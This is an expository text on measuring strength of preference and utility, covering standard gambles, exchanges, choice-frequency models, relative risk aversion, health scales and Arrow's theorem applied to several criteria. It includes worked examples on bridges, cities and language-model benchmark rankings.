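No scores fit these judgements, because they contain the same conflict as the councillor's earlier opinions about the bridges. The improvement from repaired to steel is in a higher category than the one from timber to stone, but the improvement from repaired to timber is in a lower category than the one from steel to stone. The software flags the conflict and lists changes that would remove it, such as rating the improvement from repaired to steel as "strong".

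With that change, the scores 0, 30, 50 and 100 for repaired, timber, steel and stone meet every requirement, but so do many others. If steel stays at 50, timber can have any score above 25 and below 50. The categories therefore fix only ranges, and the software proposes one set of scores within them. The councillor still has to check the gaps between these scores and adjust them until their proportions seem right. This requires the same kind of judgement as direct rating, although the categories leave less room for error.

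### Gambles

The standard gamble replaces the question about improvements with a choice. The analyst offers the doctor either Boston for certain or a gamble that gives her San Francisco with probability p and Ann Arbor otherwise. At p = 0.9 she takes the gamble, and at p = 0.5 she takes Boston. The analyst varies p until she is indifferent, say at 0.7. If she ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, then

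u(Boston) = p × u(San Francisco) + (1 − p) × u(Ann Arbor)

and rearranging gives

p = [u(Boston) − u(Ann Arbor)] / [u(San Francisco) − u(Ann Arbor)]

The right-hand side is a ratio of differences, which is what an interval scale preserves. With Ann Arbor at 0 and San Francisco at 100, Boston gets 70. (She gave it 60 when she rated the cities directly, and whether the two numbers ought to agree is a separate question.)

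John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified the use of expected utility in the 1940s with a theorem about people who rank gambles. The theorem requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. The ranking must also be continuous, so that if Boston ranks between San Francisco and Ann Arbor, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as Boston. Finally, it must satisfy independence, which means that mixing two gambles with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, never changes which one is better. For example, if the doctor prefers Boston to some gamble, she must also prefer a coin toss between Boston and Chicago to a coin toss between that gamble and Chicago.

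Anyone who meets these conditions has a utility function u whose expected value ranks all the gambles, and every other function that does this has the form au + b. Independence lets the probabilities enter as simple weights. As with differences, this result depends on the form of the representation. The cube of expected utility would rank the gambles in the same order, but it would not be an average of utilities. After the war, economists who overlooked this argued for years about whether the new utility was cardinal. William Baumol titled a 1958 paper on the subject "The cardinal utility which is ordinal".

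The standard gamble also assumes that people take the stated probabilities at face value. Suppose someone is indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If this person treats the chance as 50%, the utility of $40 is halfway between the utilities of $0 and $100. But the person would also be indifferent if they valued money in proportion to its amount and treated the chance of winning as 40%. Suppes and Winet made this point about an early experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, whose results could be used to measure either utility or subjective probability, depending on which of the two one took for granted.

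One remedy, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926, is to use a single event that the person considers as likely as not. Offer the doctor a choice between two gambles on it. One gives her San Francisco if the event happens and Ann Arbor if it doesn't, while the other gives her Boston or Chicago. Each prize has a weight of one half, so she should take the gamble on San Francisco and Ann Arbor exactly when

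u(San Francisco) + u(Ann Arbor) > u(Boston) + u(Chicago)

which is the same as

u(San Francisco) − u(Boston) > u(Chicago) − u(Ann Arbor)

Her choice thus orders two utility differences, for moves that a ranking of the cities can't compare.

A suitable event can be hard to find. Baccelli and Mongin describe the trouble Suppes, Donald Davidson and Sidney Siegel had when they tried this with small sums of money in the 1950s. Their subjects seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die came up odd or even, so the experimenters ended up using a die with one of two nonsense syllables, ZEJ or ZOJ, on each face. They could then derive utility scores for some of the subjects, but they could not tell from the data whether people follow expected utility.

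### Payments and exchanges

Suppes and Winet also wanted methods that don't involve gambling. In one, a person owns two goods, y and v, and can pay to trade up from y to x or from v to u. If the person would pay at least as much for the first trade as for the second, Suppes and Winet count the first as at least as big an improvement.

If Jones would pay $30 for one replacement and $20 for the other, the $30 improvement is bigger, but it may not be one and a half times as big, so the payments can't be used directly as scores. Suppes and Winet assume only that a bigger improvement always brings a bigger payment, which is much weaker than assuming that the two are proportional. The cardinal scale comes from the order of many such payments together with the difference axioms. Any commodity could replace money as long as more of it is always better or always worse, and Suppes and Winet suggest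 work as an alternative. Baccelli and Mongin point out that the method also requires that Jones's ranking of amounts of money not depend on which goods he has, and that for any difference between goods, some amount of money exactly makes up for it.

Their other method does without payments. A housewife who owns none of six appliances receives two of them, say a toaster and a waxer. She may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, she keeps the waxer and has a waffle iron. If she trades the waxer, she keeps the toaster and has a blender. Choosing the waffle iron therefore shows that

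u(waffle iron) + u(waxer) ≥ u(toaster) + u(blender)

and moving two terms across gives

u(waffle iron) − u(toaster) ≥ u(blender) − u(waxer)

This works only if the value of a pair is the sum of the values of its parts. A waffle iron may be worth more to someone who also has a mixer for the batter, and then the choice is evidence about the value of the pair, not the value of the improvement. Suppes and Winet knew this and thought that experiments could test whether the values add.

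A housewife who dislikes both trades would normally refuse them, so the experimenter may have to force a choice between two losses. To Baccelli and Mongin, this seems no stranger than choosing between lotteries, and experiments on decisions often put people in artificial situations. Alternatively, they suggest, the experimenter can offer only improvements and use sign reversal to work out the losses. They conclude that exchanges are the most promising way to learn about strength of preference from choices. But in 1965, ten years after the proposal, Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had used either the payments or the exchanges.

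### Trade-offs between criteria

If outcomes differ on two or more criteria, one criterion can be used to measure improvements on another. The decision maker only has to say which outcomes are equally good, without comparing improvements. In this version of bisection, the midpoint of a range is the level at which she would give up the same amount of another criterion to get from the bottom to that level as from that level to the top.

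Smith and Dyer work through an example with quality of life q, which runs from 0.2 to 1, and years of life, which go up to 50. They suppose that a person's overall value is q times the square root of the number of years, with consumption held fixed. Starting from 50 years, the person gives up d years for either half of the improvement in quality. The midpoint q then has to satisfy two equations:

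0.2 × √50 = q × √(50 − d)

q × √50 = 1 × √(50 − d)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives 0.2/q = q, so q = √0.2, or about 0.447, and d is 40 years. If the analyst had asked directly for the level halfway between 0.2 and 1, the same person would have said 0.6.

This method assumes that some overall score is the sum of separate scores, one for each criterion. Giving up 40 of the 50 years then lowers the score by the same number of points whatever the quality of life, so the two halves must be equal. In the example, taking logarithms turns the product into such a sum. When scores on several criteria may be added is a large, separate question. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that trade-offs can yield an interval scale, and Luce and John Tukey proved it independently in 1964 by algebraic methods. Luce and Suppes think this result did more than any other to persuade psychologists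 that they could measure things without physically joining them end to end.

The questions are hard to answer because the person has to find q and d together, so that both trades are exactly even. Smith and Dyer warn that people may forget the other criterion and compare the improvements directly, which in this example would give 0.6 instead of 0.447.

### Choice frequencies

People don't always choose the same way twice. Methods based on choice frequencies assume that the closer two outcomes are in value, the more often a person's choice between them will vary.

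In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model in which the value a person assigns to an outcome varies each time they consider it. Each value is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) around that outcome's average, and the person picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. The difference between two outcomes' averages is then z × σ, where σ is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the difference between the draws, and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to how often the person picks one outcome over the other. If σ is the same for every pair, it can serve as the unit of the scale.

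In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a simpler formula. Each outcome has a positive strength s, and the probability of choosing a over b is s(a) / [s(a) + s(b)]. The odds of choosing a over b are therefore s(a)/s(b), and the logarithm of the odds is log s(a) − log s(b). The logarithms of the strengths correspond to Thurstone's averages.

The two models usually give similar results. Suppose a person picks a over b two times out of three, and b over c two times out of three. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds are 2 to 1 for each pair, so they are 4 to 1 for a over c, and the person should pick a over c 80% of the time. In Thurstone's model with equal spreads, z is 0.43 for each pair and 0.86 for a over c, which corresponds to 81%. In both models, the score difference between a and c must equal the a–b difference plus the b–c difference, so the observed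 frequency of choosing a over c can be used to test the other two frequencies.

L. J. Savage thought of a case that fails the test. A boy can hardly choose between a pony and either of two bicycles, but he slightly prefers the pony to the ordinary bicycle and the fancy bicycle to the pony. If he picks the one he slightly prefers 52% of the time in both cases, Thurstone's model with equal spreads predicts that he will pick the fancy bicycle over the ordinary one 54% of the time, but he would actually pick it every time. Baccelli and Mongin note that Luce and Suppes, who discussed the example at length, could not fully answer it.

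Thurstone's general formula allows σ to be smaller for similar things, such as two bicycles. That could explain the boy's choices, but then the frequencies alone would not show how far apart the outcomes are. The spread may also depend on the rest of the list. Luce and Suppes report that in experiments where people had to identify which of several signals they had just received, the estimated spread was about three times as large with seven possible signals as with two.

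Choice frequencies also can't measure the size of a difference when one option is always chosen. If the doctor picks San Francisco over Ann Arbor every time, the data fit any sufficiently large gap in value. The analyst has to rank other cities between the two, close enough in value that her choice between each city and the next sometimes varies, then estimate the gap for each pair and add up the gaps.

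## Do all cardinal scores measure the size of an improvement?

The doctor gave Boston 60 points when she rated the cities directly, but her answers about gambles implied a score of 70. Both scores are on interval scales, but they give different ratios between improvements. By her ratings, going from Ann Arbor to Boston is 1.5 times as big an improvement as going from Boston to San Francisco (60 points against 40). By the gambles, it is about 2.3 times as big (70 against 30). If both scores measured her strength of preference, at least one of them would be wrong. Many decision analysts think these two kinds of score measure different things, because answers about gambles also depend on how a person feels about taking risks.

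### What a difference in utility means

As in Ramsey's method, a choice between two even-chance gambles orders two differences in utility. Someone who prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x, and who ranks gambles by expected utility, has

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z)

This person's choice does not by itself show that they prefer w to x by more than they prefer y to z. It may seem to, because the gamble on w and z gives them w instead of x half the time and z instead of y the other half, so the gain from x to w appears to outweigh the loss from y to z.

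This reading dates back at least to 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli argued first that each extra unit of wealth is worth less to a person than the one before, and only then that people should rank gambles by the average worth of their outcomes. Fishburn (1988) explains in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* that this theory can account for someone who turns down an even chance of winning $21,000 or losing $20,000. The wager gains $500 on average, but losing $20,000 may matter more to that person than winning $21,000. In the 1970s, the economist John Harsanyi defended a similar view, that preferences between gambles should depend only on how strongly people feel about the outcomes.

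R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa rejected this reading of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory in 1957. As Baccelli and Mongin restate their argument, a difference in utility can mean only what the axioms behind the utility function allow, and those axioms are about which gamble a person prefers and don't compare improvements. Daniel Ellsberg had objected to the same reading in 1954. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, make the converse point that the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk. Baumol's phrase "the cardinal utility which is ordinal" also reflects the objection, since the evidence for this cardinal score consists entirely of rankings.

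The argument also assumes that a change in one prize matters equally whatever the other prize is. Suppose a coin toss will decide the doctor's city, and tails gives her Boston. Changing the heads prize from Ann Arbor to Boston removes all uncertainty, while changing it from Boston to San Francisco creates some. If tails gives her San Francisco instead, changing the heads prize from Boston to San Francisco removes the uncertainty. A doctor who values certainty for its own sake could therefore think that Ann Arbor to Boston is the bigger improvement in the first case and Boston to San Francisco in the second.

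Rakesh Sarin's *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives conditions under which utility differences measure strength of preference. The key condition is that when a coin is flipped, how a person compares improvements under heads must not depend on what they get under tails. Dyer and Sarin note that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't guarantee this, so an analyst who wants to treat utility as strength of preference has to check it separately.

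### Absolute and relative cardinality

Baccelli and Mongin call a score v absolutely cardinal if the only permissible changes to it have the form av + b, whatever formula connects the score to the person's preferences. A utility function is only relatively cardinal.

The table shows someone whose utility for money is the square root of the amount. The last column squares the expected utility.

| Option | Expected utility | Expected utility squared |
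|---|---|---|
| $0 for certain | 0 | 0 |
| $25 for certain | 5 | 25 |
| Even chance of $0 or $100 | 5 | 25 |
| Even chance of $25 or $100 | 7.5 | 56.25 |
| $100 for certain | 10 | 100 |

The two columns rank the options in the same order. Squaring preserves the order of numbers that are zero or more, so it can't reverse any ranking of gambles here. (It could if some expected utilities were negative, since −3 is greater than −4 but 9 is less than 16.) Squaring does change the gaps between the scores of the sure amounts. Going from $0 to $25 and going from $25 to $100 each add 5 points in the middle column, but they add 25 and 75 points in the last one.

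A gamble's score is the average of its outcomes' scores only in the middle column, but the person's choices fit both columns equally well, so we can't tell from those choices which column's gaps between scores are right.

Scores for strength of preference are also only relatively cardinal, so Baccelli and Mongin don't require absolute cardinality for measuring improvements. Their criterion is whether the axioms are about comparisons of improvements.

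### Relative risk aversion

Suppose the utilities in the table belong to Lena, who values money in proportion to its amount. For her, going from $25 to $100 is three times as big an improvement as going from $0 to $25, although both moves add the same utility. Marco has the same utility function but values money by the square root of its amount, so he considers the two improvements equally big. Lena and Marco would make the same choice between any two gambles for money. For example, each would accept $25 in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing.

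Economists would call both of them risk averse, because they would settle for $25 instead of a gamble that pays $50 on average. Dyer and Sarin argue that this label combines how much a person values each extra unit with how the person feels about risk itself. In their example, someone is indifferent between three oranges and an even chance of eight oranges or none. If going from no oranges to three is as big an improvement for this person as going from three to eight, the person values each extra orange less, and the risk itself doesn't affect the choice. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk neutral.

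We can find someone's relative risk attitude by comparing two amounts. One is the midpoint in value, which splits the range into two equally large improvements. The other is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is as good as an even chance of getting either end of the range. A person whose certainty equivalent is below the midpoint is relatively risk averse. The table adds Nadia, who values money by its square root but ranks gambles by their average payment.

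| Person | Value | Utility | Midpoint of $0 to $100 | Certainty equivalent | Relative risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | x | √x | $50 | $25 | Averse |
| Marco | √x | √x | $25 | $25 | Neutral |
| Nadia | √x | x | $25 | $50 | Seeking |

The usual measure would classify Nadia as risk neutral, because she takes an even chance of $100 or nothing to be as good as $50. But she also thinks that going from $0 to $50 is a much bigger improvement than going from $50 to $100, so she is risk seeking relative to her own view of the improvements. The doctor is relatively risk averse. She rated Boston at 60, but found it exactly as good as a gamble that gives her San Francisco with probability 0.7 and has an average value of 70 by her own ratings.

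The same separation works at a single point on a smooth scale. John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow measured risk aversion in the 1960s by −u″/u′, which is how sharply the utility function bends relative to its slope. If we write utility as a function f of value, so that u(x) = f(v(x)), and differentiate twice, we get

−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ × (−f″/f′)

The term −v″/v′ shows how quickly extra money loses its value. The fraction −f″/f′ is Dyer and Sarin's measure of relative risk aversion. Lena and Marco both have a total of 1/(2x). For Lena, it comes entirely from f, because her value function is a straight line, and for Marco it comes entirely from v. (Economists already used the term "relative risk aversion" for x times the Pratt–Arrow measure. To avoid confusion, Fleisher (1985), in *A New Measure of Attitude Towards Risk*, calls Dyer and Sarin's concept "intrinsic" risk aversion.)

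David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued in 1979 that a rational person's relative risk aversion should be the same at every level of value. Utility must then be either a straight-line function of value or an exponential one, such as −e^(−kv) for someone who is relatively risk averse. Lena gives up $25 of the average payment to avoid an even chance of $0 or $100. If we add $300 to both prizes, her certainty equivalent is about $348, so she gives up only about $2. This doesn't meet Bell and Raiffa's standard, under which she should give up $25 in both cases because the extra $300 adds the same value to each prize.

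A person can meet Dyer and Sarin's standard and still take bigger risks with money as they get richer. If extra money matters less to a rich person, v′ is smaller, so the same relative risk aversion contributes less to the Pratt–Arrow measure. Dyer and Sarin suggest this may help explain why economists find it natural to assume risk aversion falls with wealth.

The distinction also matters when several experts each assess one criterion. If each expert answers questions about gambles, the combined score mixes their different attitudes to risk. Dyer and Sarin would ask the experts only for value functions and then apply a single risk attitude, chosen by the decision maker or agreed by the group. They also suggest that if a car buyer can answer questions about gambles on cost but not on appearance, the analyst could work out the buyer's relative risk attitude from cost and apply it to appearance.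 This assumes that a person's relative risk attitude is the same for every criterion, which they offered as a conjecture to test.

### Experiments comparing value and utility

The two functions differed in most experiments that measured both in the same people, several of which Fleisher reviews. Amos Tversky found in 1967 that they were not linearly related for his eleven subjects, even when the outcomes were fairly trivial. Gregory Fischer asked ten people about choosing a job and rejected a linear relation for five of them. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* (1984), a later analysis of Fischer's data, also reports that the two functions behaved differently. They differed for all four people Maurice Allais reported on from a 1952 experiment, and for 30 of 43 people in a larger study of job choice by Imran Currim and Rakesh Sarin.

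The differences don't all go the same way. In *An empirical investigation of relative risk aversion*, Keller (1985) compared the functions in 29 cases and found them the same in only three. Relative risk aversion occurred in ten cases, so it can't be assumed for everyone.

Krzysztofowicz (1983), in *Strength of preference and risk attitude in utility measurement*, tested whether a person's relative risk attitude stays the same from one decision to another. According to Fleisher, six experts on water resources considered a reservoir whose managers must announce a planned release before they know the season's water supply. Each expert first valued different amounts of water with no uncertainty, which gave a value function. They then assessed the utility of the same amounts twice, once after a forecast of very low supply and a low planned release, and once after a forecast of very high supply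 and a high planned release.

Within each decision, the results supported Bell and Raiffa's hypothesis of a constant relative risk attitude. Across the two decisions, however, three of the six experts switched between risk-averse and risk-seeking. Fleisher suggests that the forecasts may have caused this by changing what counted as a gain. Almost any amount of water looks like a gain after a very low forecast and a loss after a very high one, and people often avoid risks with gains and take them with losses. Six experts are too few to show how common such switches are, but three switches are enough to make it unsafe to assume, without checking, that a risk attitude measured in one decision applies to another.

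*The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* reports a much larger study, which assessed 253 farmers facing uncertain crop prices in two consecutive years. The study concluded that risk attitude and strength of preference are distinct. An exponential relation between utility and value fitted the farmers' answers better than a linear one, as Bell and Raiffa's argument predicts.

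The main evidence against a gap comes from *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007). The experimenters asked 47 students in France to compare two gambles. One paid 5,000 francs with probability 1/3 and 2,000 otherwise. The other paid a different prize with probability 1/3 and 1,000 otherwise, and the experimenters adjusted that prize until the student was indifferent, at 8,048 francs on average. They then replaced the 5,000 with the student's answer and repeated the question until they had six steps, ending at 26,810 francs on average. Each step makes up for the same disadvantage, a two-thirds chance of getting 1,000 francs instead of 2,000, so the steps are equal in utility even if the student gives a probability of 1/3 more or less weight than 1/3.

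The students also judged improvements directly, without gambles. They started from 5,000 francs and their own first step, then named amounts that made each further step an equally big improvement. Their sixth step ended at 30,161 francs on average, about an eighth higher than with the gambles, but the difference was not statistically significant at any step.

The experimenters also asked 34 of the students a more traditional question: what was their certainty equivalent for a gamble that paid the top amount with probability 2/3 and 5,000 francs otherwise? Under expected utility, the average answer, 13,329 francs, should be two thirds of the way up the utility scale, but the equal steps had put 18,023 francs at that level. Earlier research had found that people typically treat a chance of 2/3 as if it were about 51%. With that correction, 13,329 francs is about halfway up the scale, where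 the equal steps had put 14,244 francs.

Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that utility and strength of preference agree once we allow for the way people weight probabilities. For example, Lena could value an even chance of $100 at $25 because she treats an even chance as if it were one in four. Her caution would then come from the weight she gives the probability, and her utility could be proportional to money, like her value. The older experiments assumed expected utility, so some of the gaps they found may have come from probability weighting. Different ways of measuring utility from gambles also disagreed with one another about as much as they disagreed with value scores.

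But the French experiment compared averages for the whole group, used hypothetical prizes and applied the same typical correction to everyone. The results for individual students were too noisy to be significant. An analyst with a single client still can't assume that the client's two scores will match.

### The ordinalist objection

All these experiments assume that people's value scores mean something. Many economists doubt this, for the reasons that R. G. D. Allen gave in 1935 and Mark Machina in 1981. As Smith and Dyer summarise the objection, a judgement about which improvement is bigger doesn't correspond to any choice, real or hypothetical. The doctor can choose between Boston and San Francisco, but not between moving from Boston to San Francisco and moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago, because she can't start in two cities at once.

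Baccelli and Mongin point out that the objection contains two claims. The first is that preferences are only rankings of outcomes, and the second is that choices can reveal only such rankings. Someone who accepts the second can still believe that people have stronger and weaker preferences, and try to learn how strong they are by introspection.

Suppes and Winet defended introspection even though they preferred evidence from choices. They wrote that in many areas of economics and statistics "there seems little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection". But introspective answers are hard to check. An analyst can look for contradictions among a person's judgements, but consistent answers may still be wrong. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest also checking whether the judgements agree with utilities derived from choices. In their experiment the two agreed on average, which is a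 good reason to think that such judgements can help predict behaviour. This doesn't fully answer Machina, who could accept that the judgements help predict behaviour and still ask what a "bigger improvement" is.

Exchanges are an attempt to answer the objection with actual choices. Baccelli and Mongin judge a method by whether it uses genuine choices and whether its axioms are about the size of improvements. Gambles and choice frequencies meet only the first condition. In their view, exchanges meet both, such as the housewife's decision to trade her toaster or her waxer. A critic could say that people in an experiment have no reason to answer truthfully unless they keep the appliances they choose. Baccelli and Mongin reply that famous experiments on gambles have the same problem, so a critic who rejects exchanges for this reason would have to reject those experiments too.

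A stronger reason to doubt that exchanges measure the size of an improvement is that the method assumes a pair of appliances is worth the sum of its parts. Fishburn notes that adding scores in this way makes them unique up to a change of the form av + b even when the evidence is an ordinary ranking, just as averaging does for gambles. An ordinalist can therefore accept the housewife's choice as a ranking of pairs and deny that it measures the size of improvements. The method works only if she agrees that her trades reflect which improvement is bigger, and that again requires introspection.

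Willingness to pay has a similar limitation. Dyer and Sarin define it as the amount of money that would make the worse outcome as good as the better one. They warn that this amount measures an improvement only if the value of extra money doesn't depend on which outcome the person has. The condition fails if, for example, an extra $1,000 is worth 2 points to a patient who is seriously ill but 4 points to the same patient when mildly ill, because the patient can then enjoy spending it.

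| Improvement in health | Gain in value | Value of $1,000 at the start | Equivalent payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill to mildly ill | 10 points | 2 points | $5,000 |
| Mildly ill to well | 16 points | 4 points | $4,000 |

The payments make recovery from serious to mild illness look like the bigger improvement, although it is smaller in value. The analyst could not tell that the payments were misleading without already knowing the patient's strength of preference.

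Each of these replies needs a further assumption to infer strength of preference from choices. A person choosing among certain outcomes may not need that assumption, since a ranking is enough. Dyer and Sarin likewise accept that a utility function is enough if the only aim is to rank gambles. The case for measuring improvements is stronger when a decision affects people who start from different positions.

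### Comparing improvements in health

Harvey and Østerdal make this case for public health. A patient choosing between treatments starts from the same state of health whichever one they pick, so they only need to rank the results. A health service deciding whom to treat, however, has to compare changes from different starting points. They therefore consider comparisons of improvements as meaningful for a society as comparisons of final outcomes are for an individual.

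Suppose one treatment would take a patient from 0 to 25 on a scale of strength of preference for health, and another would take a different patient from 25 to 100. If both patients have Lena's attitude to risk, their utilities are the square roots of these scores, so each treatment adds 5 points of utility. A health service that added up these utilities, which are derived from gambles, would have no reason to prefer either treatment, even though the second patient's gain is three times as large in strength of preference. The two scales differ because of the patients' attitude to risk, yet neither treatment has to involve any risk. *Cardinal Scales for Health Evaluation* therefore recommends scales that measure changes in health directly, as an alternative to ordinal scales and scales derived from gambles.

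Harvey and Østerdal also show when it is right to add such scores across people. Their main condition is that when two policies produce equally good changes for everyone except one person, society's comparison of the policies must agree with the comparison of that person's two changes. If this always holds, and suitable scores exist, the score for the whole population is a weighted sum of the individual scores. The weights are equal only if society is indifferent to who receives a given improvement. This indifference is an ethical judgement that measurements of patients' preferences cannot replace.

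Their argument is less direct when a policy affects the whole population, because every option then starts from the same distribution of health. They reply that society already has to compare changes for groups with different starting points, such as the young and the old, and that changes for the whole population are similar enough to compare in the same way. They also allow the scores to measure wellbeing instead of preference. Pareto had noted that the two can differ, as when a medicine would make a child healthier but the child would much rather not take it.

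Many health studies ask people to place health states on a rating scale. Bleichrodt and Johannesson propose treating these ratings as a measurable value function, and they offer a consistency test of whether a person's answers support this. Other studies score each health state separately and calculate a treatment's benefit by subtracting one score from another. This assumes that people are indifferent between equal gains in utility from different starting points. *Comparing increments in utility of health. An individual-based approach* tested that assumption on a sample of people in the UK. The results indicated that subtraction could lead health services to spend money on the wrong treatments, and that asking people to value changes in health directly would reflect their preferences better.

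## Can rankings on several criteria be combined into one decision?

When a decision involves several criteria, people often grade each option on each criterion and add up the grades. If the grades record only order, the totals depend on which numbers are chosen to represent them. Suppose option A gets a 3 and a 1 on two criteria, option B gets a 2 on both, and higher grades are better. The table shows their totals under three sets of numbers that preserve the order of the grades.

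| Numbers used for grades 1, 2, 3 | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | A |
| 1, 4, 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 | B |

A has the higher total whenever the step from 2 to 3 is bigger than the step from 1 to 2. Neither step contains the other, so a ranking can't show which is bigger. Averaging the grades fails for the same reason, because an average is the total divided by the number of criteria. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) make this objection to standard tests of AI models, which often average a model's scores even when one criterion, such as interpretability, has only an ordinal scale.

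### Rules that use only order

Suppose the council judges its four bridges by cost, load capacity and appearance, and knows only how they rank on each, with the cheapest ranked first on cost.

| Place | Cost | Load | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Timber | Steel | Stone |
| 2nd | Repaired | Stone | Timber |
| 3rd | Steel | Timber | Repaired |
| 4th | Stone | Repaired | Steel |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Timber dominates the repaired bridge, so the council can drop the repair without deciding which criteria matter most. None of the timber, steel and stone bridges dominates another, so the council can't use dominance to choose between them.

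Lexicographic choice works like alphabetical order. The council ranks the criteria by importance, compares the bridges on the first, and uses each later one only to break ties. Timber wins if cost comes first, steel if load does, and stone if appearance does. This method always produces a ranking, but even a tiny difference on the first criterion outweighs any difference on the others. If cost came first, a timber bridge that cost $1 less than a stone one would beat it even if the stone bridge could carry ten times the load.

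The council could instead compare the bridges in pairs and prefer whichever is better on more criteria. Timber beats steel on cost and appearance, steel beats stone on cost and load, and stone beats timber on load and appearance. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever bridge the council picks, another is better on two of the three criteria. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785.

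Cycles like this also occur in real data. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three measures of language models' accuracy and efficiency, and found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

A Borda count avoids cycles by giving each option points for its place on each criterion and adding them up. With four bridges, first place on a criterion earns 4 points, second place 3, third place 2 and last place 1.

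| Bridge | All four bridges | Repaired bridge withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Timber | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| Stone | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Steel | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| Repaired | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | – |

Timber wins when all four bridges are on the list. If the council withdraws the repaired bridge, which had no chance of winning, the other three tie. A councillor who wants steel could then propose a second steel bridge that ranks just below the first on every criterion. The first steel bridge would win with 9 points, against 8 for timber and 7 for stone.

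Gordienko and colleagues found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects. In high school world history, they ranked 15 models by their average place on accuracy, speed and brevity, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude-3-Opus fell from two places above GPT-3.5 to one place below it. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude-3-Opus's place on speed but not GPT-3.5's.

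Engineers often use pairwise comparison charts, which give an option a point each time it beats another option on a criterion. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) show in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs* that these charts give the same results as a Borda count. Timber's nine Borda points, for example, are its six wins plus one point for each of the three criteria. They accept that the charts' results therefore depend on which other options are listed, but doubt that this matters as much in practice as in theory.

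### Arrow's theorem for criteria

Each of these rules has a flaw, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every rule of this kind must have one. Arrow was writing about voters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes, the same theorem covers criteria if we put them in the place of people. It concerns rules that take a ranking of the options on each criterion and produce an overall ranking. Arrow's conditions then become:

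- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings on the criteria.
- Ordering: the overall ranking is complete and transitive, so it has no gaps or cycles, though it may have ties.
- Weak Pareto: if one option is better than another on every criterion, it is better overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two options depends only on how those two rank against each other on each criterion.
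- Non-dictatorship: there is no criterion on which being better always makes an option better overall.

With at least three options and at least two criteria, no rule meets all five conditions.

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Ordering, because it leaves most pairs undecided |
| Lexicographic choice | Non-dictatorship, because the most important criterion always prevails |
| Majority of criteria | Ordering, because it can produce cycles |
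| Borda count | Independence |

If pairs that dominance leaves undecided were treated as ties, the ranking would not be transitive. Stone would tie with both timber and the repaired bridge, even though timber would be better than the repaired bridge.

Independence differs slightly from the requirement that withdrawing an option should change nothing, because it applies when the list of options stays fixed and their rankings change. The Borda count violates independence too. Suppose new estimates make both steel and the repair more expensive than stone. Stone moves from fourth to second on cost and now beats timber by 10 points to 9, even though timber is still cheaper than stone and the order of the two bridges is unchanged on every criterion.

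With two criteria, the proof is short. Suppose a rule ranks timber, steel and stone by cost and appearance and meets the first four conditions. If timber is cheaper than stone but stone looks better, the rule must rank one above the other or rank them equally. Suppose it ranks timber above stone.

The combined ranking also follows cost when timber is cheaper than steel but steel looks better. By independence, stone's position can't affect how timber and steel compare, so we can choose it freely. Suppose the order from best to worst is timber, stone, steel on cost, and stone, steel, timber on appearance. The combined ranking puts timber ahead of stone by assumption, and stone ahead of steel because stone is better on both criteria. By transitivity, it puts timber ahead of steel. Repeating the argument for other pairs shows that the combined ranking follows cost whenever the two criteria conflict.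 A similar step covers options that tie on appearance, so cost is a dictator.

If the rule ranked timber and stone equally, it would still rank timber above steel. Cost would then decide every conflict, including the one between timber and stone, so timber and stone could not have tied. If the rule ranked stone above timber, appearance would be the dictator.

Weighting the criteria unequally doesn't avoid the problem, because none of the conditions requires equal weights. Suppose load and appearance get one vote each in the majority rule and cost gets more than one. If cost has fewer than two votes, stone still beats timber and the cycle remains. If it has exactly two, stone ties with timber, even though timber beats steel and steel beats stone. If it has more than two, cost outvotes the other two criteria combined and becomes a dictator.

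Arrow's theorem rules out a general rule that the council could adopt in advance and rely on for every possible set of rankings. The council can still choose a bridge, and some sets of rankings cause no trouble, for example when one bridge is best on every criterion.

### Cardinal scores with separate units

Replacing the council's rankings with interval-scale scores on each criterion is not enough by itself, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 when he extended Arrow's framework to cover such scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scores for different people must also be comparable, and the same applies to scores on different criteria.

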